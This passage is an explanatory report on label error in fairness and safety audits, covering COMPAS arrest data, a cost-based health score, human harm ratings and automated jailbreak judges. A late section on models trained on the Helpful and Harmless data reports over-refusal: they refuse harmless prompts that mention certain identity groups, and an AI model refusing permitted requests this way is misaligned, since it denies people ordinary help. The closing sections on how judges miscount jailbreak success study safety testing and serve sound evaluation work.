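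COMPAS had rated 349 of the 1,488 as medium or high risk. If all 294 hidden reoffenders were among those 349, 55 flags were mistaken, and the actual false positive rate is 55 out of 1,194. If none were, the rate is 349 out of 1,194. The number of white reoffenders rises to 1,260 either way, and COMPAS gave low scores to between 461 and 755 of them.

| | White defendants, by rearrest | White defendants, true rate if α = 0.12 | Black defendants, by rearrest |
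|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23.5% | 4.6% to 29.2% | 44.9% |
| False negative rate | 47.7% | 36.6% to 59.9% | 28.0% |

Neither range reaches the rate for black defendants, so the error rates still differ even though the base rates are equal by construction. For most ways of distributing the hidden reoffenders across scores, the disparity is larger than the one ProPublica reported. This counts against a common reading of Chouldechova's formula in the argument about COMPAS, where many people took it to mean that unequal error rates were just a by-product of unequal base rates.

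Counting hidden reoffenders, the white defendants who reoffended without being caught, cannot shrink both racial gaps in COMPAS's error rates. Counting one with a low score raises the white false positive rate towards the black rate, but it also adds a reoffender whom COMPAS missed, which raises a white false negative rate that was already too high. Counting one with a high score lowers both rates. In these data, the white false positive rate rises only if fewer than 23% of hidden reoffenders had high scores, and the white false negative rate falls only if more than 52% did. Anywhere in between, both gaps grow. If hidden reoffenders had the same mix of scores as the white reoffenders whom police caught, the white false positive rate would drop to about 16% and the false negative rate would not change.

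At ProPublica's cut-off, which flags defendants who score above 4, no amount of undetected reoffending among white defendants would make COMPAS miss equal shares of white and black reoffenders. Even if all 349 flagged white defendants with no new arrest had reoffended undetected, COMPAS would still have missed 35% of white reoffenders, compared with 28% of black ones.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a data processing error that had inflated the overall two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error had little effect on the observed false positive and false negative rates. But the bounds also depend on the rearrest rate, so correcting the dataset would shift their exact endpoints.

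### Verdicts that change with very little label error

Northpointe's defence of COMPAS is more sensitive to undetected reoffending than ProPublica's accusation. The company's side cited calibration, and COMPAS does pass a standard statistical test of calibration when the outcome is rearrest. According to *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, it would fail that test if just 20 white defendants had reoffended without being rearrested, provided all of them had a score of 8. That arrangement is extreme, but 30 such defendants would be enough even if no more than a tenth of the reoffenders at any score had escaped rearrest.

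The researchers also found the opposite case, in which a score that appears biased may not be. They built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing records and tested it on about 55,000 offenders. Measured by rearrest, the score clearly overestimated the risk for white offenders. But it would be well calibrated if 1,001 white reoffenders had escaped arrest, which is 6.9% of all white reoffenders under that assumption. Adjusting the score to match rearrest might therefore introduce a bias against black offenders. If enough white reoffenders had escaped arrest, the original score could underestimate white offenders' risk.

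All of this depends on who the hidden reoffenders are. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, looked at about 3.5 million violent incidents with one victim and one offender, recorded by police in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. Police made an arrest in 56% of cases with a white offender and 42% of those with a black offender. The gap was widest for aggravated assault (62% and 44%) and robbery (36% and 19%), and small for murder and rape. The hidden offenders in these records of violent crime are therefore disproportionately black, the opposite of the 2020 assumption.

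Much of the gap comes from geography. In Memphis, victims and police identified 89% of simple assault offenders as black, and 26% of these assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, 57% of offenders were identified as black, and 54% of assaults led to an arrest. Within each city, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates. The records cover only crimes that police knew about, so they cannot show who commits the rest.

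The opposite assumption about the COMPAS data gives a different answer. If the white records are correct but about 500 of the 805 flagged black defendants with no new arrest had in fact reoffended, the false positive rates would be equal, at about 23%. The black false negative rate would fall to 22%, further from the white rate. That would be a lot of hidden offending, but the arrest records don't rule it out. COMPAS's general score covers both drug offences and assaults, and the evidence on arrests points in opposite directions for the two.

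### A health score that predicted costs

In the COMPAS reanalysis, the second outcome was hypothetical. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) had the same limitation in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, which used data on 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. They knew whom police had arrested again but had to simulate who had reoffended, because unreported crimes leave no record. Hospitals can more easily test against a second outcome because they know both what a patient's care cost and how ill the patient was.

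Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, used this to study a commercial score that helps US health systems decide which patients get extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. They obtained the scores and health records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The software did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's healthcare costs in the following year.

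The score was fair as a prediction of cost, since black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, at $5,147 and $4,995 a year at the median score and $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5%. But at the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, anaemia, kidney failure and hypertension in black patients than in white patients with the same score.

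The two findings are consistent because black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues list other obstacles that could explain the gap, including transport, time off work, distrust and doctors' own biases. A score that predicts cost accurately must then underrate the illness of black patients. This is an example of the previous section's calibration result in a live system. Because the label's error differed by group, a score that was equally calibrated on cost was unequally calibrated on illness.

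The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the programme's threshold with sicker black patients just below it, until black and white patients near the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of automatically identified patients who were black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new scores on the same data in the same way, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest risk on each score.

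| Outcome predicted | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three performed reasonably well on every outcome, so a developer comparing overall performance would have had little reason to worry about the choice. Yet the share of black patients nearly doubled from the first row to the third.

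The score's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. On one measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the model's inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

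Human review had a much smaller effect. Doctors could see patients' records before deciding on enrolment, and 19.2% of the patients who entered the programme were black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

### The second outcome has errors too

A count of chronic conditions is a closer measure of illness than a medical bill, but it only includes conditions that doctors diagnosed. In *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020) objected that a score could be fair by that count and unfair by some other sign of illness. They proposed treating health as an unobserved variable that causes many imperfect measurements.

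They used the synthetic version of the hospital's records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. The commercial software was not available, so they built an imitation whose ranking of patients correlated with the original's at 0.82. A standard fairness correction on cost only slightly reduced the racial gap in chronic conditions. They then fitted a model in which one hidden variable, health, explained eight measurements, including cost, chronic conditions, blood pressure and several blood tests. Scores based on predictions of that variable left almost no gap.

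Boeschoten and colleagues say that this approach "removes the unfairness detected previously." It does so by building a new score, which does not show that the old one was fair. The test also somewhat favors the new score, because the number of chronic conditions was one of the measurements used to build it. The Pennsylvania example is a clearer case of a verdict that could change from unfair to fair.

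The same model can estimate how much each measurement differs by race between equally healthy patients. It estimated that costs were 21.9% higher for white patients. The estimated difference in chronic conditions was even larger on the model's scale, which suggests that the condition count used to expose bias in the cost-based score is itself skewed. The paper is inconsistent about the direction. A table's caption implies that black patients have more recorded conditions at the same level of health, but the text's interpretation of the cost figure would imply fewer. Obermeyer's count exaggerated the gap if black patients have more recorded conditions, and understated it if they have fewer. The blood tests make it unlikely that the gap is only an artefact of diagnosis.

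The hidden-variable model assumes that the measurements are unrelated once health is fixed. If poor access to doctors lowers both a patient's costs and the number of recorded diagnoses, the model may overestimate that patient's health.

Outside knowledge can help correct for biased labels. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) predicted diabetes from survey data that recorded only diagnoses. They assumed that people without insurance have to be sicker before a doctor diagnoses them, and adjusted for this using public health research on how common diabetes is. Their predictions were more accurate and more equitable than those of a model trained on diagnoses alone. Where such knowledge is limited, they recommend a sensitivity analysis that varies the unknown quantities and measures how much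 the predictions change.

### Bounds too wide to decide anything

Sensitivity analysis avoids strong assumptions but often gives a vague answer. Among white defendants, COMPAS ranks a person who was arrested again above one who was not about 69% of the time, and the figure for black defendants is the same. With α at 0.12, *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* puts the true figure for white defendants anywhere from 51%, barely better than chance, to 84%. Reaching either limit would require all the hidden reoffenders to be at one end of the scores. The paper's simulations suggest that they would be more spread out, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about who avoids arrest.

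In *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues extended the method to other fairness tests and other faults in the data. A user describes the suspected fault in a diagram of causes and effects and sets a limit on its size, and a solver returns the range of possible results. The researchers examined 14 datasets commonly used in fairness research and judged that 69% had a flawed stand-in for the outcome of interest. In 85%, the data included outcomes for only part of the relevant population, as when a bank knows about repayment only for people it lent to.

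Realistic amounts of these faults often produced ranges so wide that the fairness test was uninformative. Demographic parity was the most robust and predictive parity the least, which agrees with how easily the calibration of COMPAS broke. An auditor can still learn from a wide range that a reported parity result depends on untested assumptions about the labels, but not whether the system is fair.

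### Applying this to harm labels

The same bounds apply to a message filter with little change. In the first test of the two-dialect company, raters marked 200 messages in dialect B as harmful, and the filter flagged 160 of them and let 40 through. It also flagged 80 of the 800 that raters marked harmless. Suppose an auditor learns that 100 of the 200 were really harmless, but not which ones. The filter let only 40 of the 200 through, so it must have flagged between 60 and 100 of the mislabeled messages. Adding the other 80 harmless messages it flagged, its true false positive rate in dialect B is between 140 and 180 out of 900, or 15.6% to 20%.

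The whole range lies above the 10% in dialect A, so the filter treats harmless messages in dialect B worse, however its mistakes overlap with the raters'. The true false negative rate could be anything from 0% to 40%, a range too wide to show how often the filter misses threats. The auditor can also calculate how many messages must be misread to guarantee a higher false positive rate in dialect B. If at least 45 of the 200 are misread, that rate stays above 10% regardless of overlap.

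This works because the errors go one way and the labels for dialect A are correct. The arrest data suggest that the first condition may not hold, since police seemed to miss more white offenders for drug crimes and more black offenders for robbery. Raters might likewise overreact to insults in an unfamiliar dialect but miss threats in it. A single error rate for the dialect would hide this difference, so an auditor would do better to set separate limits for each kind of harm.

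A second outcome is harder to find for messages than for patients, because no measurement like a blood test can show whether a message is a threat. It will usually have to be another set of human judgments, perhaps from people who speak the dialect, since more raters of the original kind would probably misread the messages in the same way.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also warn that giving a model more information can make it worse at predicting crime. If two people have the same arrest record, the one who lives in a more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer to build up that record there, but is more likely to be arrested again. In the researchers' simulations, adding neighbourhood data improved a model's predictions of arrests but, when neighbourhood had little influence on behaviour, worsened its predictions of crime. Similarly, a filter that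 can detect a writer's dialect might agree with its raters more often but judge harm less accurately.

The label experiment on the hospital data may be the easiest part to copy. A company could train the same filter on several defensible labels, such as whether a message threatens someone, whether its recipient objected to it, and whether a speaker of the dialect finds it abusive. It could then compare how many messages each version flags in each dialect. Large differences between versions would show, before anyone reports a parity result, that the choice of label matters, though not which label is right.

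## Studies of human harmfulness ratings

Researchers have checked people's harm labels against those of other raters who had more information, came from different backgrounds or were asked a different question. The labels often differ, though not always because someone made a mistake.

### Telling raters about dialect

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues examined several widely used collections of posts that people had labeled for toxicity. Posts with features of African American English were more likely to be labeled toxic. Classifiers trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect or if its author identified as African American.

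Sap and colleagues then ran an experiment in which some raters saw only a tweet, while others also learned its likely dialect or its author's likely race. Raters who knew the dialect were significantly less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive.

This shows that the labels depended on information that ordinary labelling tasks leave out. It does not prove that the informed raters were right, since some may have been reluctant to call a black writer offensive.

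Two years later, Xuhui Zhou and colleagues, including Sap, asked whether developers could keep such labels and fix the classifier instead. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, they found that existing methods for reducing a classifier's reliance on cues such as swear words and dialect did little to prevent biased behaviour. They then tried correcting the labels, guided by a language model's rewrites of dialect tweets in more standard English. Even these synthetic labels weakened the link between dialect and toxicity, and they concluded that relabelling worked better than debiasing the classifier.

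The classifiers tested in both studies are long out of date. The newer studies described below mostly have different raters judge the same material, so they cannot show whether raters today would react to a dialect, or to being told about it, as raters did in 2019.

### Raters from thirty groups

DICES, a dataset Google researchers released in 2023, contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations by unusually large groups of people. In one part, 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to AI-generated images with a dataset called DIVE.

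Researchers recruited people in the US and UK in roughly equal numbers from 30 groups, defined by two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. After quality checks, 637 raters remained. Each saw about 50 of 1,000 images, with the prompts that produced them. Raters scored each image from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), once for how harmful they found it themselves and once for how harmful they thought other people would find it.

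Agreement among the raters was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Demographic groups differed, but only slightly. When a woman and a man scored an image for harm to themselves, the probability that the woman's score was higher was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability that a black rater's score was higher than a white rater's was 0.57, the largest gap between ethnic groups. The oldest and youngest raters hardly differed, at 0.503.

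The study also grouped raters by age and ethnicity together. Black raters aged 18 to 27 had an agreement of 0.33 among themselves and 0.24 with everyone else, the largest such ratio in the study. But 0.33 is still low, so even in this group, knowing a person's demographics would not help a company much in predicting how that person would rate a particular image.

Small differences can still change labels, because companies often use only three to five raters per item. To simulate this, Rastogi and colleagues drew five ratings of each image from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set and compared the verdicts. They repeated this 100 times and kept the images on which the verdicts differed in the same direction at least half the time. Of the 450 images in the bias category, the pools of South Asian, Latinx and black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (5% to 6%) that the remaining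 raters would have passed. White raters passed 17 that the others flagged.

These differences are between groups of raters, whereas a parity test compares groups of items. Disagreement between raters becomes group-dependent label error only if one side is wrong and the disputed items fall mostly in one group of items. That could easily happen here, since many of the bias images concern a particular ethnicity, nationality or religion.

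### Scoring safety classifiers against different raters

DIVE also lets researchers test directly how a safety classifier's error rate changes when different people supply the labels. The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to find innocent-looking prompts that produce unsafe pictures. Five professionals trained in safety policy had already judged each image. Rastogi and colleagues compared these raters' majority vote and the verdicts of two automated classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma.

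The researchers calculated how often each source missed an image that the diverse raters considered unsafe. To get one verdict per image from these raters, they took the higher of each person's two harm scores and then the most common value across raters. They counted an image as unsafe if that value reached a threshold, which they varied.

All three sources had high false negative rates on bias. On explicit images their rates were lower, and on violent images only the policy raters and LlavaGuard did better. The researchers show these rates as curves across the thresholds. They also report how often the three sources agreed with each other:

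| Category | Images | All three said safe | All three said unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 450 | 307 (68%) | 16 (4%) |
| Explicit | 300 | 115 (38%) | 51 (17%) |
| Violent | 250 | 87 (35%) | 21 (8%) |

If a company tested either classifier against the policy raters, the classifier and the raters would agree that most bias images are safe. That agreement would be poor evidence of safety if the diverse raters are right, because the classifier and the policy raters' labels would share some mistakes.

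For individual demographic groups, the researchers give only the correlation between the classifiers' output and the group's ratings. They did not calculate the classifiers' false negative rates using each group's ratings as the truth. The study therefore shows that replacing policy raters with a diverse pool matters, but not how much a classifier's false negative rate would change if, say, only white or only black raters supplied the labels.

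The choice of images also exaggerates the problem. The researchers deliberately favoured images that had divided the policy raters. The five policy raters had unanimously called 44% of the images in the original collection unsafe, compared with only 5.5% of those in DIVE. Removing so many obvious cases raises the policy raters' miss rate, and probably the classifiers' too.

*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same ratings, gives a figure of 25% for images that a majority of policy raters called safe but the diverse raters considered unsafe. The paper does not specify whether this is a share of the whole set, but if it is, it comes to about 250 images. If a filter flagged all of them, they would count as false positives under the policy raters' labels and correct detections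 under the diverse raters' labels.

The diverse raters were sometimes more lenient than the policy raters, and gave a score of zero to many violent images that the policy raters had called unsafe. Rastogi and colleagues also note that in DICES the experts' labels leaned further towards "unsafe" than the crowd's did, the reverse of the overall pattern for images. A company therefore cannot assume that expert labels always err in the same direction.

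The cause of the difference is also unclear, because nobody recorded the policy raters' demographics. It could come from their training, their backgrounds or both.

### Harm to oneself and harm to others

*Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) examines the reasoning behind the scores, using the same 637 raters and 1,000 images. Agreement among the three papers is therefore not replication. The table gives average scores on the scale from 0 to 4, excluding "unsure" answers.

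| Raters | Harm to self | Harm to others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.29 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.22 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |

Every group thought other people would find the images more harmful than they themselves did. The gap between groups also depended on the question's wording. Black raters rated the images 0.39 points higher than white raters did on harm to self, but only 0.19 points higher on harm to others. If the instruction is just "rate how harmful this is", each rater has to choose which of the two questions to answer.

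The gaps between groups of raters weren't confined to images about sex, gender, race or nationality. The researchers tested whether women and non-white raters were reacting more strongly to images of people like themselves. When they removed 350 sexual or gender-related images, the difference between women and men hardly changed. Removing 200 images about race and nationality also made almost no difference to the gap between white and non-white raters.

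Raters also left 5,372 comments, which show that many were judging things outside the task. Some treated a badly drawn face as a sign of pain, while others called the same kind of distortion harmless. Some rated the prompt instead of the picture. One image, made from a prompt about red paint on a sleeping man, looked to many like a man covered in blood, and several commenters noted that the rating depended on knowing about the paint.

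The comments are less representative than the scores. A third of the raters left none, while 90 people left more than 20 each.

### Picking the less harmful reply

Another common way to collect labels is to show raters two replies from a chatbot and ask which is worse. Anthropic collected part of its Helpful and Harmless dataset this way, and developers have trained more than 200 models on the dataset. Crowdworkers, who were given no definition of harm, tried to provoke harmful replies and then chose between two of them. The reply they preferred became the "harmless" example.

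Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read and classified about 4,200 of these preferred replies, a tenth of the total. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the chatbot refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the chatbot had failed, for example by producing nonsense or not understanding the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and the crowdworkers had presumably chosen them because the alternative was worse.

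So the crowdworkers may have answered their question correctly almost every time. The mistake comes later, if a tester treats "less harmful than the other reply" as "harmless" and counts a filter as wrong for flagging any of that 43.7%.

The auditors' own labels are open to question too, since the authors did the sorting and only one of them read most conversations. As a check, they labelled 400 conversations a second time. Agreement measured by Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, was a moderate 0.50. Yet the totals barely moved, with 184 and 183 conversations marked unhelpful, 162 and 170 harmful, and 54 and 60 acceptable. (The second set of figures adds up to 413, so at least one must be a misprint.)

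With totals like these, a kappa of 0.50 means that the two rounds agreed on about 70% of the 400 conversations. The other 120 or so got a different label the second time, but the changes mostly cancelled out. The audit's percentages are therefore more reliable than its individual labels. Testers need reliable individual labels to measure a filter's error rate, because they compare its output with the label on each item.

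Chehbouni and colleagues also trained small, older language models on the dataset. A version of GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of harmless prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% of those that used the word "young" and 20% of those that used "older". When the researchers removed every training conversation that mentioned any of 50 identity terms, refusals fell for almost all the groups.

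The cause could be the makeup of the dataset rather than misreading by raters. Some identity terms, such as "Muslim" and "Jewish", appeared more often in the part of the dataset where people were trying to provoke the chatbot, and a model can learn that association even if every label is correct. The refusal counts are somewhat inflated because the researchers searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which a confused model also produces.

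### Carelessness, missing context and differing values

Raters may disagree because of carelessness, missing information, or different values. Better labelling can fix the first two problems, but disagreements over values would remain even among attentive, fully informed people.

Carelessness is the easiest cause of disagreement to detect. In DIVE, each rater saw five plainly harmless images, such as a photo of an Irish dog, as attention checks. The researchers also reviewed raters who finished very quickly or answered inconsistently. They recruited 23 to 25 people for each of the 30 groups and kept 637 in total, so they excluded at least 50. Agreement among the remaining raters was still only 0.24, which suggests that carelessness explains a fairly small part of the disagreement.

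Checks for careless rating can also remove sincere raters. DIVE's reviewers rechecked anyone who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times. That pattern could come from someone clicking through without looking or from someone who is hard to offend. The reviewers read the individual answers before excluding anyone, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

The problem in dialect B is missing context, and the 2019 experiment suggests that telling raters what they need to know could help. DIVE let raters answer "unsure" and give a lack of cultural knowledge as the reason. This helps only if raters realise that they are missing something, so a person who mistakes a friendly idiom for a threat would have no reason to choose "unsure".

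One disagreement in the audit looks more like a difference in values. A chatbot said it would not call itself a supporter of Black Lives Matter because it would prefer the movement to be less confrontational. One annotator marked the reply harmful and another marked it acceptable. Both could understand the reply, and it is hard to think of a fact that would settle their disagreement.

Wang and colleagues found some statistical support for the role of values. They used a language model to identify moral language in the raters' comments. Comments about caring for others or about purity, a moral concern connected with disgust, were associated with higher harm scores and slightly lower agreement. These results depend on the language model having classified the comments correctly.

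A company can roughly separate the causes of disagreement by changing one thing at a time. If raters change their answers when they see the same item again, the labels are unreliable. If they change their answers after a speaker of the dialect explains a phrase, they lacked context. If they still disagree after both steps, adding more raters will only show how many people hold each view. An automated judge trained on the majority's answers would then learn the majority's values along with any mistakes.

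### Items with more than one reasonable rating

A single rater may also think that two answers are reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It can arise when an item lacks context or when the instructions don't fully define a word such as "toxic". Most labelling tasks require raters to pick one answer (forced choice), which hides the indeterminacy. Raters can instead be allowed to select every answer that could reasonably apply, which the researchers call a response set.

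Suppose raters must say whether a message is toxic. Of these raters, 20% think that only "yes" is reasonable, 50% think that only "no" is, and 30% think that both are. If the last group picks at random when forced to choose, 35% of all raters will say "yes" and 65% "no". A company can then summarise the same opinions in four ways:

| What raters may select | Summary | Result for this message |
|---|---|---|
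| One answer | Majority vote | No |
| One answer | Share choosing each answer | Yes 35%, no 65% |
| All reasonable answers | Every answer that at least half selected | Yes and no |
| All reasonable answers | Share selecting each answer | Yes 50%, no 80% |

Forced choice loses information. In mathematical terms, if *θ* lists the share of raters with each response set, and the matrix *F* gives the probability that raters with a given set will pick each answer, the forced-choice shares are

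*O* = *Fθ*.

The company sees *O* but not *F* or *θ*. A result of 35% "yes" could come from the opinions above, or from raters who are all certain, 35% of them of "yes" and 65% of "no". Guerdan and colleagues prove that *θ* can be recovered from *O* only if the task tells raters what to do when several answers seem reasonable, for example by adding a "maybe" option for such cases.

How people and judges resolve doubt matters when a company uses human ratings to choose an automated judge. Suppose a judge's response sets, the answers it finds reasonable, match the raters' exactly. If people in doubt always say "no" and the judge in doubt always says "yes", 20% of people might call a message toxic while the judge does so 50% of the time. The judge would look inaccurate despite this agreement, and a judge with different views could score better only because it resolves doubt as people do.

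Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect on 11 rating tasks with eight commercial language models as judges. The usual forced-choice methods selected judges that performed as much as 30% worse than those selected using response sets. On a toxicity task built from online comments, Mistral Small ranked seventh of eight under forced choice, where Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first, but it was the best judge when measured against response sets. These models are now old, so the size of the change in ranking matters more than which model ranked first.

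The size of the loss depends on how often a person who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The researchers had to assume this rate because the people who rated those comments had given only forced-choice answers. In an analysis with five judges, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best choice at assumed rates up to 20%. At 30%, its decisions to allow or remove a comment matched the human decisions 55% of the time, compared with 84% for Mistral Small, a relative loss of about 34%.

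The share of comments counted as toxic was even more sensitive to the assumed figure. It doubled when that figure rose from zero to 5%. Asking raters for all the answers they find reasonable would replace this assumption with data.

In simulations, careless errors by human raters changed the ranking of judges less than forced choice did, because these errors affect every judge's score. They still distorted estimates of how common toxicity was.

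### Settling disputes with a written policy

A company might reply that it doesn't need everyone to agree about harm, because it can define harm in a policy and train raters to apply it. Once the policy covers a case, a rater who departs from it has made an error, whatever their values. For example, a rule that criticism of a political movement is acceptable would settle the Black Lives Matter case.

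There is good evidence that this approach makes labels more consistent. In DIVE, an average of 4.1 out of 5 policy raters gave an image the same verdict, while about 15 of roughly 32 diverse raters gave it the same score. The policy raters had fewer options to choose from, which makes agreement more likely, but the gap is large. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item on a task with complete instructions was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on a task without them.

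The company can also apply its policy after collecting response sets. Using the same ratings, one company might remove any comment that many raters could reasonably call toxic, while another might remove only those that few could reasonably defend. Under forced choice, each rater privately decides how strict to be, and the company cannot reverse that decision afterwards.

A policy can't guarantee that its own definition of harm is right. The policy raters agreed closely, but they passed many of the bias images that the diverse raters flagged. If the policy left out those kinds of bias, the policy raters applied it correctly, and the complaint is against whoever wrote it. A company that reports equal error rates under a written policy should therefore publish the policy too, so that the people it affects can object to its definition of harm.

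A policy also can't supply missing context. A rule against threats of violence would not help a rater who mistakes a greeting in dialect B for a threat.

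## Automated judges compared with human labels

A jailbreak test can produce thousands of replies from each chatbot, too many for people to read, so most testers use an automated judge. Researchers have had people label some of the same replies to measure how often judges are wrong and whether they mislabel some chatbots' replies more often than others'. The researchers usually treat the majority human label as correct, even though people also disagree about what is harmful.

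### How a judge's mistakes change the reported rate

Let α be the share of a chatbot's replies that really are harmful. A reply can add to the reported attack success rate in two ways. It may be harmful and the judge catches it, which happens for TPR × α of all replies, or it may be harmless and the judge flags it anyway, which happens for FPR × (1 − α). Adding the two gives the formula that Chouldechova and colleagues use for tests with one reply per request:

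expected attack success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Both error rates measure the judge's mistakes. In the paper's example, two chatbots each actually comply with half of all harmful requests, and the judge labels 80% of each chatbot's replies correctly.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's true positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's false positive rate | 16% | 30% |
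| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

For chatbot A the sum is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. Anyone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that chatbot B was much less safe.

Equal accuracy does not prevent this, because accuracy counts both kinds of mistake together, while the error in the reported rate depends on the difference between them. Subtracting α from the formula shows that the reported rate exceeds the true rate by the share of replies that are false alarms minus the share that are misses. On chatbot A, 8% of replies are false alarms and 12% are misses, so the reported rate is 4 points too low. On chatbot B, the shares are 15% and 5%, so the reported rate is 10 points too high. With 80% accuracy and a true rate of 50%, the reported rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

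A judge distorts a comparison between two chatbots less when its true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are the same for both. The gap between the reported rates is then the true gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR), so a judge that does better than chance will rank the chatbots correctly on average but make them look more alike than they are. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, a true gap of 20 percentage points becomes 12.

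False alarms matter most for chatbots that are already fairly safe. If 1% of replies are harmful and the judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 5% of harmless ones, the reported harm rate is 5.9%, and about 85% of the flagged replies are harmless. The difference in reported rates between two such chatbots therefore mostly reflects how often the judge wrongly flags each one's harmless replies.

Some evidence suggests that judges' error rates differ between chatbots. In a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT was the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, reversing the order of the two models. Andriushchenko and colleagues also noted that both kinds of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response for harm, which rarely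 happened with other models.

A judge's error rates may also vary with reply length. In another study, attack success rates fell as chatbots wrote longer replies. Extra text at the end seems unlikely to make a harmful reply harmless, so a change in the judge's error rates is a likelier explanation. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each chatbot, but jailbreak studies rarely do so.

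### Trained classifiers and prompted models

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies, each labelled by three people. One judge was a classifier trained for this task by the developers of HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The other three were general chat models given a short instruction to grade the reply.

In the table, precision is the share of flagged replies that the human majority also called harmful, and recall is the true positive rate. The last column, derived from Gao's figures, is the attack success rate that each judge's labels would give.

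| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

Changing only the judge moves the result from 3% to 53%. The classifier catches nearly all the harm but flags too much. The chat models are usually right when they flag something, but they miss a large and unpredictable share of the harm. Qwen2.5-7B would look like the best of the four judges on precision alone.

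Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This gives TPR × α, the share of replies that are harmful and flagged by the judge. For the classifier, the result is 44%, very close to the human figure. For Qwen2.5-3B, the correction lowers the rate from 3% to 2.7%, even further from the human figure, because it removes false positives but doesn't add back the harmful replies the judge missed. Correcting for both kinds of error requires a sample with trusted labels that includes replies the judge marked safe.

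The two kinds of judge may differ less than they appear to here. The chat models were small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so different wording might have raised their recall. The classifier also had an advantage because its developers had used these same replies to validate it.

It flagged about 16% of the harmless replies in Gao's set, but 26.8% of those in the tests for *JailbreakBench* (2024), another public benchmark, largely because of harmless examples that the researchers had added. They chose Llama 3 70B as their judge instead, partly for its low false positive rate, and accepted that this might lower the success rate of every attack. That trade is reasonable for a ranking if the judge misses harm equally often in every group, but otherwise the ranking can still be wrong.

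### Near-chance accuracy on hard cases

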